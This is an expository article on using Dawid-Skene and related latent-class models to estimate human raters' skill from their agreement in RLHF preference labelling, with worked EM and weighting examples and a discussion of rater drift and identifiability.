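# Estimating raters' skill from their agreement with one another when skill changes over time: Dawid-Skene models and human feedback

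## Human feedback, unequal raters and the missing answer key

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its responses. Software can test whether code runs or a sum is right, but not whether advice is tactful or a story is engaging, so developers use RLHF for such tasks and pay people to judge the responses. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique candidate replies. A week later Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported from an internal document that some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

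Raters in a pool of that size differ in skill, and each rater's skill changes over a campaign of several months. A developer would like to give the better raters more weight, but has no list of right answers to check them against. Dawid-Skene models, a family of statistical methods, estimate each rater's accuracy using only the pattern of agreement among raters. The standard versions assume that this accuracy never changes.

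### From votes to a trained model

Raters usually work on comparisons: they see a prompt and two responses, A and B, and record a vote for the better one. Many projects also ask how much better it is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Raters had seven options for each vote: three strengths of preference for A, three for B, and "neither is valid". They justified each vote in a sentence or two.

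Raters work from the developer's written guidelines. One of the OpenAI guides that Cox saw describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on comparisons, said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project like this, a "correct" vote is therefore one that matches the answer its developers want.

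The votes then train a model, usually in one of two ways. The older way starts with a reward model, which gives each response a score r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to votes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning the vote. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons. The formula is old but still used. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with only this objective. Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score well.

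Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. The language model under training, which the literature calls the policy and writes π, supplies the score itself. For a response y to a prompt x the score is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), apart from a term that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It measures how much likelier the policy has become to write y than a frozen reference model, π_ref, usually a copy of the starting model. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the policy to that reference. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for one comparison, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write it out, is

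−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

which is Bradley-Terry again with a different source of scores.

Both methods treat every label as correct, which makes mistakes damaging. Suppose a reward model correctly scores A two points above B. A vote for A pushes the scores further apart with a force of 1 − 0.88, or 0.12. A mistaken vote for B pulls them together with a force of 0.88, more than seven times as strong. The less likely a label is under the model, the more it changes the scores, so a wrong vote on an easy comparison has a large effect.

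### Several votes, one label

Projects buy several votes per comparison because any single vote may be wrong. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But this gain depends on the raters being about equally skilled. If one rater is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The project would do better to use only the best rater's votes, if it knew who that was.

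In practice, the gains from voting are modest. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study in which raters compared summaries, taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

A majority vote also discards the margin and the minority's reasons, which may have been good. Huang and colleagues complain that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Some projects keep the margin. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which concerns judgements of speech, reports 3–0 and 2–1 outcomes separately, and its team collected 20 votes on each of 30 comparisons to see whether majorities from panels of three would hold up in a larger panel. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, whose members may interpret a response differently without being careless.

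Losing the record of who voted for what does the most harm to estimates of skill, because raters' skill can't be worked out from majority labels alone. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset from 2024, has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues had to use each vote's position in the list as a stand-in for a person.

### How often raters agree

Some of the best-known agreement figures are now dated. In the 2020 summarisation study, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, against 50% for coin flips. The researchers agreed among themselves about as often, 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Weighted kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref, a dataset with four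 votes per comparison, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

The problem persists in newer work. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% between human raters on a sample of 300 pairs. But in *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons, each of which had two votes from ordinary crowd workers and two from screened experts. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. The scale allowed ties, so not every difference means that the experts preferred opposite responses.

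Some published agreement figures are much higher. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, calculated after they kept only the three votes that agreed best on each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three lay far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes similar trimming, plus the removal of raters who often disagreed with others. This filtering may well produce better training data, but agreement measured afterward is a poor guide to how often two people agree on unfiltered data.

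The meaning of this disagreement is contested. If raters mostly disagree because some of them miss things, then there is a right answer to recover, and it makes sense to ask who finds it most often. The 2020 study offers some support for this view. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement was oversight, though discussion can also raise agreement by leading people to defer to one another. Jha's data suggest a different explanation. On the 2,885 comparisons where both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers did too, the two pairs chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Carelessness is a poor explanation for that. More likely, experts and crowd workers look for different things, in which case more votes from either group would not resolve the disagreement.

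### Gold questions and their price

The traditional way to find good raters is to test them with gold questions, which are items whose answers the project fixes in advance and mixes in with the ordinary work. This is easy when raters label photographs of cats and dogs, but harder when they compare two competent replies to an open-ended request, because someone first has to establish which reply is better, and that may itself be in doubt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, reports this difficulty. When its researchers chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and they found that their disagreement complicated quality control.

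Raters can give better answers when they follow a careful procedure, but this takes more work. For the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues had raters check facts with a search engine, test code by having a language model run it, and follow guidelines written for each comparison. They also had the same raters label comparable sets of data under different conditions. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, their votes improved a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, which is within the differences between the sets themselves. Under the full protocol, the gain was 3.2 points. Few projects could do this much work for every item on which they want to test every rater.

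Experts would also need to check many items. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many votes an expert must inspect to tell a diligent rater from one who is careless on a tenth or a fifth of items. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 votes per rater, even if the expert knew what share of people would prefer each response. The number is high because most comparisons are close, and a careful vote on a close comparison looks much like a coin flip. A rater might cast 1,000 votes a week, so weekly checks would mean re-judging a large part of the work. A company with enough experts for that could have them do the rating instead, but then their ratings would need checking too.

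### Skill, and the ways it moves

Dawid-Skene models assume that each item has a latent answer, meaning a correct answer that nobody observes. For preference data, this is the answer that the people running the project want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A rater's skill, p, is the probability that their vote matches the latent answer. On a two-way comparison, a skill of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A rater with a skill below 0.5 is wrong more often than right, so their votes are informative when reversed. Skill is often rescaled as s = 2p − 1, which puts chance at zero.

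Drift is any change over time in how a rater's votes relate to the answer the project wants. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the common sources of error in preference data. Drift differs from ordinary inconsistency in that the rate or direction of a rater's errors changes. When ten raters repeated comparisons after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they chose the same side only 68.0% of the time, but that alone doesn't show drift, because raters can waver on close calls at a steady rate.

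It has several causes, and a project would want to treat them differently.

*Learning* raises skill. A rater who starts comparing computer programs in January may favour the tidier-looking one, but by March has seen many tidy programs fail and runs both before voting.

*Forgetting* lowers a rater's skill, most easily on rules that seldom apply. The guidelines for the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference included an instruction to penalise responses in the wrong language. A rater who learns such a rule in the first week and then sees no such response for two months may forget to penalise the next one.

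Fatigue lowers skill too, but rest restores it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which eighteen people compared pairs of images in five two-week batches. Showing all six criteria at once tired them, so the organisers cut each task to three criteria. In a campaign like that, a rater might judge pairs well in the morning, judge the last fifty of the day badly, and judge well again the next morning.

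*Disengagement* is a loss of motivation that rest does not cure. One contractor told Cox that they either paid "zero attention" and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Random choice lowers a rater's skill to 0.5, and sabotage lowers it further. Partial disengagement is probably more common. If a rater who is right 85% of the time when paying attention reads everything in spring but clicks at random on 40% of items by autumn, their skill falls from 0.85 to 0.71.

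In a *shift of standard*, a rater comes to apply a different criterion with the same attention and effort, and may apply it just as accurately as the old one. This can easily happen with "helpful" because the word has several readings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A single rater could move from the first reading to the second over half a year of conversations with distressed users, while voting carefully throughout.

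A *change in the written guidelines* can make a rater less accurate even if the rater judges as before. Suppose a project adds a rule against flattery in its fourth month. A vote for the more flattering reply that matched the wanted answer before the rule no longer matches it afterwards. Unlike with the other kinds of drift, the project knows the date of the change, and the change reaches all raters at the same time, provided they read the update.

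In practice these causes occur together, and a tired rater's votes can look like a bored rater's. A project without an answer key has little information beyond the votes and the record of who cast them. How can agreement among raters reveal which of them are skilled when nobody knows the right answers, and does it still do so when their skill changes over time?

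## How the Dawid-Skene model turns votes into skill estimates

When several doctors question the same patient, they may record different answers, and nobody can say for certain which record is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each doctor's error rates from the records alone.

Their paper includes a small dataset that statisticians still use. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Four of them rated each patient once and the fifth did so three times, several weeks apart, so every patient has seven ratings. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted the model to these data again in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They estimated that about 37% of patients belonged in category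 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 7% in category 4. They also estimated that the anaesthetist who rated everyone three times gave a 1 to 86% of the patients who belonged in category 1, and a 2 to another 10%. Finally, they calculated the probability that each patient belonged in each category. Most patients' categories were nearly certain, but one patient had a 39% chance of belonging in category 1 and a 61% chance of category 2.

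Both the original analysis and the new one treated the three rounds as the work of one rater with one set of error rates, so neither allowed for change between rounds.

### The model and its likelihood

Every item has a latent answer, which is one of K categories. Category k is the latent answer for a share q_k of all items. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, and its entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the rater votes l when the latent answer is k. For someone who compares two AI responses, the matrix might look like this:

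| Latent answer | Rater votes A | Rater votes B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B is better | 0.30 | 0.70 |

This rater leans towards A, so they misjudge 30% of the cases where B is better but only 10% of those where A is better.

The model also assumes that raters vote independently once the latent answer is fixed. Two good raters will still agree often, because both tend to pick the better response. But on an item where A is better, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. This assumption lets the model estimate skill from agreement. If only the latent answer can link two raters' votes, a strong link is evidence that both raters can identify that answer. When the assumption fails, for instance because raters share a misconception, the estimates can mislead.

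Together these assumptions give the probability of the whole table of votes, which statisticians call the likelihood:

P(votes) = ∏_i [ Σ_k q_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) ]

Here y_ij is rater j's vote on item i, and the product over j covers only the raters who voted on that item. The likelihood of one item's votes is a sum over the possible latent answers, since any of them could be the right one. The term for answer k is q_k, the frequency of that answer, multiplied by the probabilities of the votes cast on the item, given that the latent answer is k. The likelihood of all the votes is the product of these sums over all items. Fitting the model means finding the frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize this likelihood.

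The project has neither an answer key nor the raters' confusion matrices. An answer key would let it count each rater's mistakes, and the confusion matrices would let it use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer.

### EM on a small table of votes

Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which guesses the answers, uses them to estimate the raters' skills, uses the skills to improve the answers, and repeats. In the invented example below, five raters each judged the same six comparisons. To keep the arithmetic short, each rater has a single accuracy, and A and B are equally likely to be the better response.

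| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | A | 0.80 |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | B | 0.80 |
| 3 | B | B | B | A | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | 0.20 |
| 5 | A | A | B | A | A | 0.80 |
| 6 | A | A | B | B | B | 0.40 |

EM needs a starting guess for the probability that A is better in each comparison, and the share of votes for A is good enough. That share is 80% in comparison 1 and 40% in comparison 6.

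Now update the skills. A rater's new skill is the average probability that their votes are right. Ana voted with the majority on the first five comparisons and against it on the last, so her skill is

(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.73

Ben voted the same way and also gets 0.73. Eve gets 0.67, and Cal and Dee get 0.57 each.

The next step is to update the answers. If A is better in comparison 6, Ana and Ben were right and the other three were wrong, which has a probability of 0.733 × 0.733 × 0.433 × 0.433 × 0.333, or 0.034. If B is better, Ana and Ben were wrong and the other three were right, which has a probability of 0.267 × 0.267 × 0.567 × 0.567 × 0.667, or 0.015. After one round, the estimated chance that A is better is therefore 0.034 / (0.034 + 0.015), or 69%, even though three of the five raters chose B.

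The next round starts from these new probabilities.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of Ana and of Ben | – | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Skill of Cal and of Dee | – | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Skill of Eve | – | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Chance that A is better in 1 and 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chance that A is better in 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
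| Chance that A is better in 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Chance that A is better in 6 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The estimated answer to comparison 6 switches to A because of the votes on the other five comparisons. Ana and Ben always voted with the majority on those five, while Cal and Dee each voted against it twice. The model therefore gives Ana and Ben higher skill estimates, which makes A more likely to be the right answer in comparison 6. That in turn raises their skill estimates further.

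The same feedback makes the method overconfident when it has few votes. Six comparisons are too few to show that Ana and Ben are never wrong, or that Cal and Dee do no better than chance. The table would look the same if Ben had copied Ana.

In the full model, the skill update estimates a whole confusion matrix for each rater, and each round also updates the frequencies q_k. The method has hardly changed since 1979, and the crowdsourcing company Toloka offers the same two alternating steps in its software library.

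Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure", but it is sure only in that no round lowers the likelihood. The rounds can still end at a solution that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall. Li and Yu (2014) warn in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that a bad starting point can leave the estimates far from the truth. In their experiments, EM came close to the best achievable accuracy when most raters were better than chance, which is also when the majority vote is a good starting point.

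### What one vote is worth

The answer update contains a rule for weighting votes. Suppose each rater j has a single accuracy p_j. For one comparison, Bayes' rule gives the odds that A is better:

P(A) / P(B) = (q_A / q_B) × ∏ p_j / (1 − p_j) over those who voted A × ∏ (1 − p_j) / p_j over those who voted B

A vote for A from a rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or nine. A vote for B from the same rater divides them by nine. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

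log odds = log(q_A / q_B) + Σ w_j over those who voted A − Σ w_j over those who voted B, where w_j = log(p_j / (1 − p_j))

If the skill estimates are correct and the raters err independently, no rule for combining votes makes fewer mistakes on average than adding them up, with each rater's vote multiplied by their log-odds weight w_j. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses their vote.

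Three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, which are their natural log-odds of being correct. If the 0.9 rater votes A and the other two vote B, A wins by 2.20 to about 1.25. The odds that A is right are 9 / (2.33 × 1.5), or 2.57 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.72.

With this panel, the weighted vote always follows the 0.9 rater, so it is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right 83% of the time. The other two raters never change the weighted result, but their votes affect how likely it is to be right. That probability is 0.97 when all three agree and 0.72 when the other two both disagree with the 0.9 rater. A project could use this difference to decide which comparisons need another vote. If a second 0.7 rater also disagreed with the 0.9 rater, the probability would fall to 0.52.

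When raters choose among K options and their mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, the weight becomes log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right half the time is useless on a two-way comparison. On a question with seven options, the same rater gets a weight of 1.79, because guessing would be right only one time in seven.

In practice the skills are estimates, and log-odds weights are very sensitive to errors near the top of the scale. An estimate of 0.99 gives a weight of 4.60, while 0.999 gives 6.91. Ana's estimate of 1.00 gives an infinite weight, so if Ben's skill were less than perfect, Ana could outvote everyone else in the pool. Li and Yu therefore suggest a more cautious weight, which for two options is the rescaled skill s = 2p − 1. This is close to half the log-odds weight for raters near chance, but never exceeds 1. In their simulations, a method that repeatedly re-estimated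 skills and voted with these weights was as accurate as EM and ran much faster.

The caution makes the vote slightly less accurate. When the 0.9 rater disagrees with raters of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the cautious weights are 0.8 against 1.0, so the group wins. Log-odds weights would correctly favor the 0.9 rater's answer, but by such a small margin that the difference hardly matters.

### Raters who lean one way

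The one-coin model gives each rater a single accuracy, which is enough if the rater is equally good at recognising both answers. The name comes from treating each vote's correctness as the flip of a biased coin. The two-coin model gives each rater a separate accuracy for each latent answer. In a two-way comparison, these two accuracies determine the full confusion matrix.

Some raters need the two-coin model because their accuracy depends on which response is better. Suppose a rater favours whichever response appears on the left. She votes for the left-hand response 95% of the time when it is better, but votes for the right-hand response only 60% of the time when that one is better. Her average accuracy is 0.775, so in the one-coin model each of her votes multiplies the odds that the response she chose is better by 3.4. In the two-coin model, a vote for the left-hand response multiplies those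 odds by only 0.95/0.40, or 2.4, because she often votes that way even when the right-hand response is better. A vote for the right-hand response multiplies them by 0.60/0.05, or 12, because she rarely votes that way when the left-hand response is better.

Allowing for such leanings can overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, where category 1 is right for 20% of items. Two raters vote for category 1 and a third votes for category 2. The first two choose category 1 for 75% and 65% of the items where it is right, but also for 40% and 30% of the items where category 2 is right. The third chooses category 2 for 80% of the items where it is right and for 10% of the items where category 1 is right. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of categories 1 and 2 are proportional to 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 and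 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, so the majority's answer has a probability of only 0.11.

The same arithmetic handles raters who don't read the items. If someone votes for category 1 on 90% of items whatever the latent answer, the two probabilities in each ratio are equal, so the vote has no effect. The project doesn't have to identify and remove this rater first, though it may still want to stop paying them.

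### Extensions of the model

With K options, the full confusion matrix has K(K − 1) free numbers per rater, because each of its K rows must add up to 1. A simple comparison requires two numbers, but a seven-option scale like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference requires 42, and few raters cast enough votes to estimate that many reliably. Later models either use fewer numbers or use them to describe something the original model leaves out.

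| Model | What it estimates about each rater | Numbers per rater, two options | Numbers per rater, seven options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-coin | One accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Class-conditional | One accuracy for each latent answer | 2 | 7 |
| Full Dawid-Skene | The whole confusion matrix | 2 | 42 |
| GLAD | One ability, alongside a difficulty for each item | 1 | 1 |
| MACE | How often the rater knows the answer, and a guessing pattern | 2 | 7 |

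GLAD, which stands for Generative model of Labels, Abilities and Difficulties, adds the difficulty of items. Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same chance of success on every item with the same latent answer, but anyone can see that a fluent reply beats gibberish, and hardly anyone can reliably choose between two good essays. In GLAD, as Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, write it out, the probability that a rater votes correctly is

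P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is higher for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25. On the harder item, a rater with an ability of 0.5 would be right 53% of the time. Since ability makes so little difference there, a rater who disagrees with colleagues on a close call loses little credit for it. This suits preference data, in which many comparisons are close. The price is an extra number for every item, and an item with three votes contains little information about its own difficulty.

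Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE) models raters who sometimes don't try. Each vote is the right answer with probability c, the rater's credibility, and otherwise comes from the rater's personal guessing pattern, such as "always A" or "either, at random". This describes partial disengagement well but leaves out honest mistakes, because it assumes that a rater who tries is always right. If a rater reads every comparison carefully and is right 71% of the time, MACE would model them as knowing the answer 42% of the time and tossing a fair coin otherwise, since 0.42 + 0.58/2 = 0.71. Its "spamming" estimates are therefore weak evidence that a rater is lazy.

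Bayesian versions keep the confusion matrix and add a prior, which states what the project expects before any votes come in. The prior prevents Ana's perfect score from giving her infinite weight. In Pullin and colleagues' software, the default prior is equivalent to eight earlier votes for each latent answer, 60% of them correct. If the same prior applied to Ana's single accuracy, six right out of six would become (4.8 + 6) / (8 + 6), or 0.77, and her weight would be 1.22. The prior matters less as votes build up, so someone who was right on 540 of 600 items would get 0.896 instead of 0.900. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, explains that with a completely flat prior, the most probable estimates are the same as those from the original EM.

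Independent Bayesian classifier combination (IBCC) is a widely cited model of this type. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) fits it with variational Bayes, an approximate method that alternates between estimating answers and skills, much as EM does. Each round adds up how often a rater cast each vote for each latent answer, counting uncertain answers fractionally, and then adds the prior's imaginary votes. This gives a range of plausible matrices for each rater, so the estimated answers take into account the uncertainty about someone with ten votes. The paper also extends the model to let the matrices change over time.

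If a project doesn't know what prior to choose, a hierarchical model can estimate one from the raters, by assuming that each rater's matrix is a variation on a typical one. The less the raters with many votes differ in skill, the more strongly the model pulls newcomers' estimates towards the average. Suppose the average skill is 0.80 and a new rater appears to be right on three of five items, which would give an estimate of 0.60 from those votes alone. If raters differ little, the prior might be worth 40 imaginary votes, and the newcomer's estimate would be (32 + 3) / (40 + 5), or 0.78. If they differ more, the prior might be worth only four votes, and the estimate would be 0.69.

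### How the models compare

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested six models and majority voting on four collections of language judgements. Three collections had ten votes per item from paid crowd workers, who judged which sense a word had, whether one sentence followed from another, or the order of events. The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players make judgements such as whether a phrase mentions something new or something already mentioned. This collection had 5,892 items and 294 players, with a median of seven votes per item. All four had answer keys, so the researchers could check both the inferred answers and the inferred skills.

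The choice of method made almost no difference to accuracy on word senses and the order of events. For word senses, every rater was already right more than 95% of the time, so there was little to gain from telling them apart. The models differed more in accuracy on the other two collections.

| Method | Correct answers, sentence task | Correct answers, game | Correlation with true skill, sentence task | Correlation with true skill, game |
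|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| One matrix for all raters | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Item difficulty only | 0.89 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Rater ability and item difficulty | 0.93 | – | 0.89 | – |

On the sentence task, only models that distinguished between raters did better than majority voting. Modelling item difficulty alone did not help, and adding it to a model that already included rater ability did not raise accuracy. The game data were too sparse for the researchers to fit the difficulty models. Preference projects may face the same problem, since they often buy fewer than seven votes per comparison.

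The Dawid-Skene model improves accuracy by a few percentage points. It improves estimates of skill by more, and this matters more for deciding whom to trust. Among 19 established players of the game, comparing each player with the majority gave a correlation of 0.65 between estimated and true accuracy, while the Dawid-Skene model gave 0.99.

The game also had seven players who had confessed to spamming. They almost always answered that a phrase was new. Since that is the most common answer, their median accuracy was 55%, and some did better than the weakest honest players, so a ranking by accuracy would not have separated the two groups cleanly. The confusion matrices did. In one spammer's matrix, the probability of answering "new" was at least 92% in every row. In one honest player's matrix, the probability of the correct answer was between 72% and 96% in each row, and the most confusion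 was between two kinds of phrase that look alike.

No model was best at everything. On the word-sense data, where half the raters had cast 20 votes or fewer, the original Dawid-Skene model was the worst at predicting held-out votes. It fitted six numbers to each rater, and so picked up chance patterns along with the rater's habits. The hierarchical version avoided this but did badly on the game, where a few excellent players had cast most of the votes and many weak ones had cast a handful each. Its prior assumed one typical player, which described neither group. A feedback project that mixes screened experts with ordinary crowd workers could run into the same problem.

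Paun and colleagues used about five items per category from the answer key while fitting the models, because the votes alone don't determine which latent category corresponds to which category in the key. The skill estimates still came from agreement among the raters.

Simpson and colleagues' test of IBCC relied much more on known answers. In the citizen-science project Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, volunteers look at telescope images and judge whether a new point of light may be an exploding star. The test covered 963 items and 1,705 volunteers, and measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen real supernova above a randomly chosen false alarm. Guessing scores 0.5, majority voting scored 0.78, and IBCC, fitted with variational Bayes, scored 0.98. However, the researchers withheld the true labels only for the items in each test fold, the portion of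 data set aside for testing, so the model could learn the volunteers' habits from true labels on the remaining items, as a project with many gold questions could. The result shows how much confusion matrices can add to a vote count, but not how well the model would have estimated them from agreement alone.

Goh and colleagues more recently compared how well methods work when votes are scarce. They work for Cleanlab, the company that publishes CROWDLAB, one of the methods they tested. They built a hard dataset from a public collection of image labels by adding people, from the least accurate upwards, until each of 10,000 images had at least one label. This took 511 people and left many images with a single label. They then used each method to pick out the images whose majority label was most likely to be wrong. Among its top 100 picks, simple agreement found 6 times as many errors as a random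 choice would have, compared with 13 times for Dawid-Skene and 16 times for GLAD.

CROWDLAB, which combines the votes with an image classifier's predictions, found 18 times as many errors with a mediocre classifier and 21 times with a good one. The classifiers alone did slightly better, at 19 and 22 times, but CROWDLAB moved ahead when each method could pick 300 images. Adding the mediocre classifier to the Dawid-Skene model as another rater made the top 100 worse, at 9 times. When an image has only one vote, the model has no agreement to learn from, and knowing the rater's general skill helps less than looking at the image. In another version of the test, with about 50 votes per image, simple majority voting was already highly accurate. This is consistent with Li and Yu's result that if raters err independently and their average accuracy is above chance, the majority's error rate shrinks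 towards zero as the panel grows.

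## When agreement reveals skill and when it misleads

Two raters who judge the same comparison agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their skills are p_i and p_j and they err independently, their agreement rate is

a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

The formula becomes simpler after rescaling. Let s = 2p − 1 as before, and rescale agreement in the same way, so that c = 2a − 1 is 0 for raters who agree half the time and 1 for raters who always agree. Then

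c_ij = s_i s_j

Counting how often two raters agree gives an estimate of the product of their skills, even if no one knows which response was better in any comparison.

### Three raters and no answer key

One product does not determine two skills. Three raters form three pairs, though, and three products are enough:

s_1 = √(c_12 c_13 / c_23)

The numerator is s_1² s_2 s_3 and the denominator is s_2 s_3, so the fraction equals s_1². Bonald and Combes (2016) based their Triangular Estimation method on this identity in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*.

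Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 66% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 54%. The rescaled rates are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so

- s_1 = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8, an accuracy of 0.9
- s_2 = √(0.32 × 0.08 / 0.16) = 0.4, an accuracy of 0.7
- s_3 = √(0.16 × 0.08 / 0.32) = 0.2, an accuracy of 0.6

Rater 1 has the highest estimated skill because the other two each agree with rater 1 more often than with each other. The formula assumes that each rater's skill is fixed. If skills change during the campaign, it mixes earlier and later skill in a way explained in a later section.

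The same approach works with more than two options if each rater's mistakes fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong ones. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019) showed in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* that the product rule then still holds, with s = (Kp − 1) / (K − 1) and c = (Ka − 1) / (K − 1).

Agreement rates are not enough for raters who favor one answer, because the two-coin model has more unknowns. Three raters have two accuracies each, which makes six unknowns, and the share of comparisons in which A is better is the seventh. Three two-way votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply seven free numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns. For full confusion matrices, *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points to tensor methods, which extend matrix algebra to tables with three or more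 dimensions.

### When several answers fit the same votes

With only two raters, an agreement rate of 66% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, 0.78 and 0.78, or 1 and 0.66 equally well. A third rater helps only if their accuracy is better or worse than chance. Bonald and Combes show that if everyone else in the pool guesses, the votes determine only the product of the first two raters' skills.

Even with three informative raters, there are two solutions. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, because reversing the sign of every s leaves every product unchanged. Agreement rates alone therefore can't distinguish a pool that is usually wrong from one that is usually right. To choose between the solutions, Bonald and Combes assume that the rescaled skills have a positive sum, so that the average rater is better than chance. *On the Impossibility of Convex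 Inference in Human Computation* (2014) gives two alternative assumptions, that every rater is at least as good as chance or that one particular rater is. The last assumption may be the easiest for a feedback project to defend, since the project needs to vouch for only one person.

The assumption can fail on some kinds of comparison. If a polished answer contains a false claim and a clumsy one is correct, most raters who don't check may prefer the polished one. On a batch of such comparisons, the model would give the lowest scores to the raters who do check.

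Skill estimates can also go wrong when the pool of raters is only slightly better than chance. In one of Bonald and Combes's simulations, two of 50 raters were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 were right about 51% of the time. Each voted on about a quarter of 10,000 items. Ten rounds of EM, started from estimates based on correlations in the votes, got 40% of the items wrong. Triangular Estimation got 19% wrong, close to the 18% expected if the raters' skills were known exactly. When the 46 were right about 58% of the time, both methods got 13% wrong.

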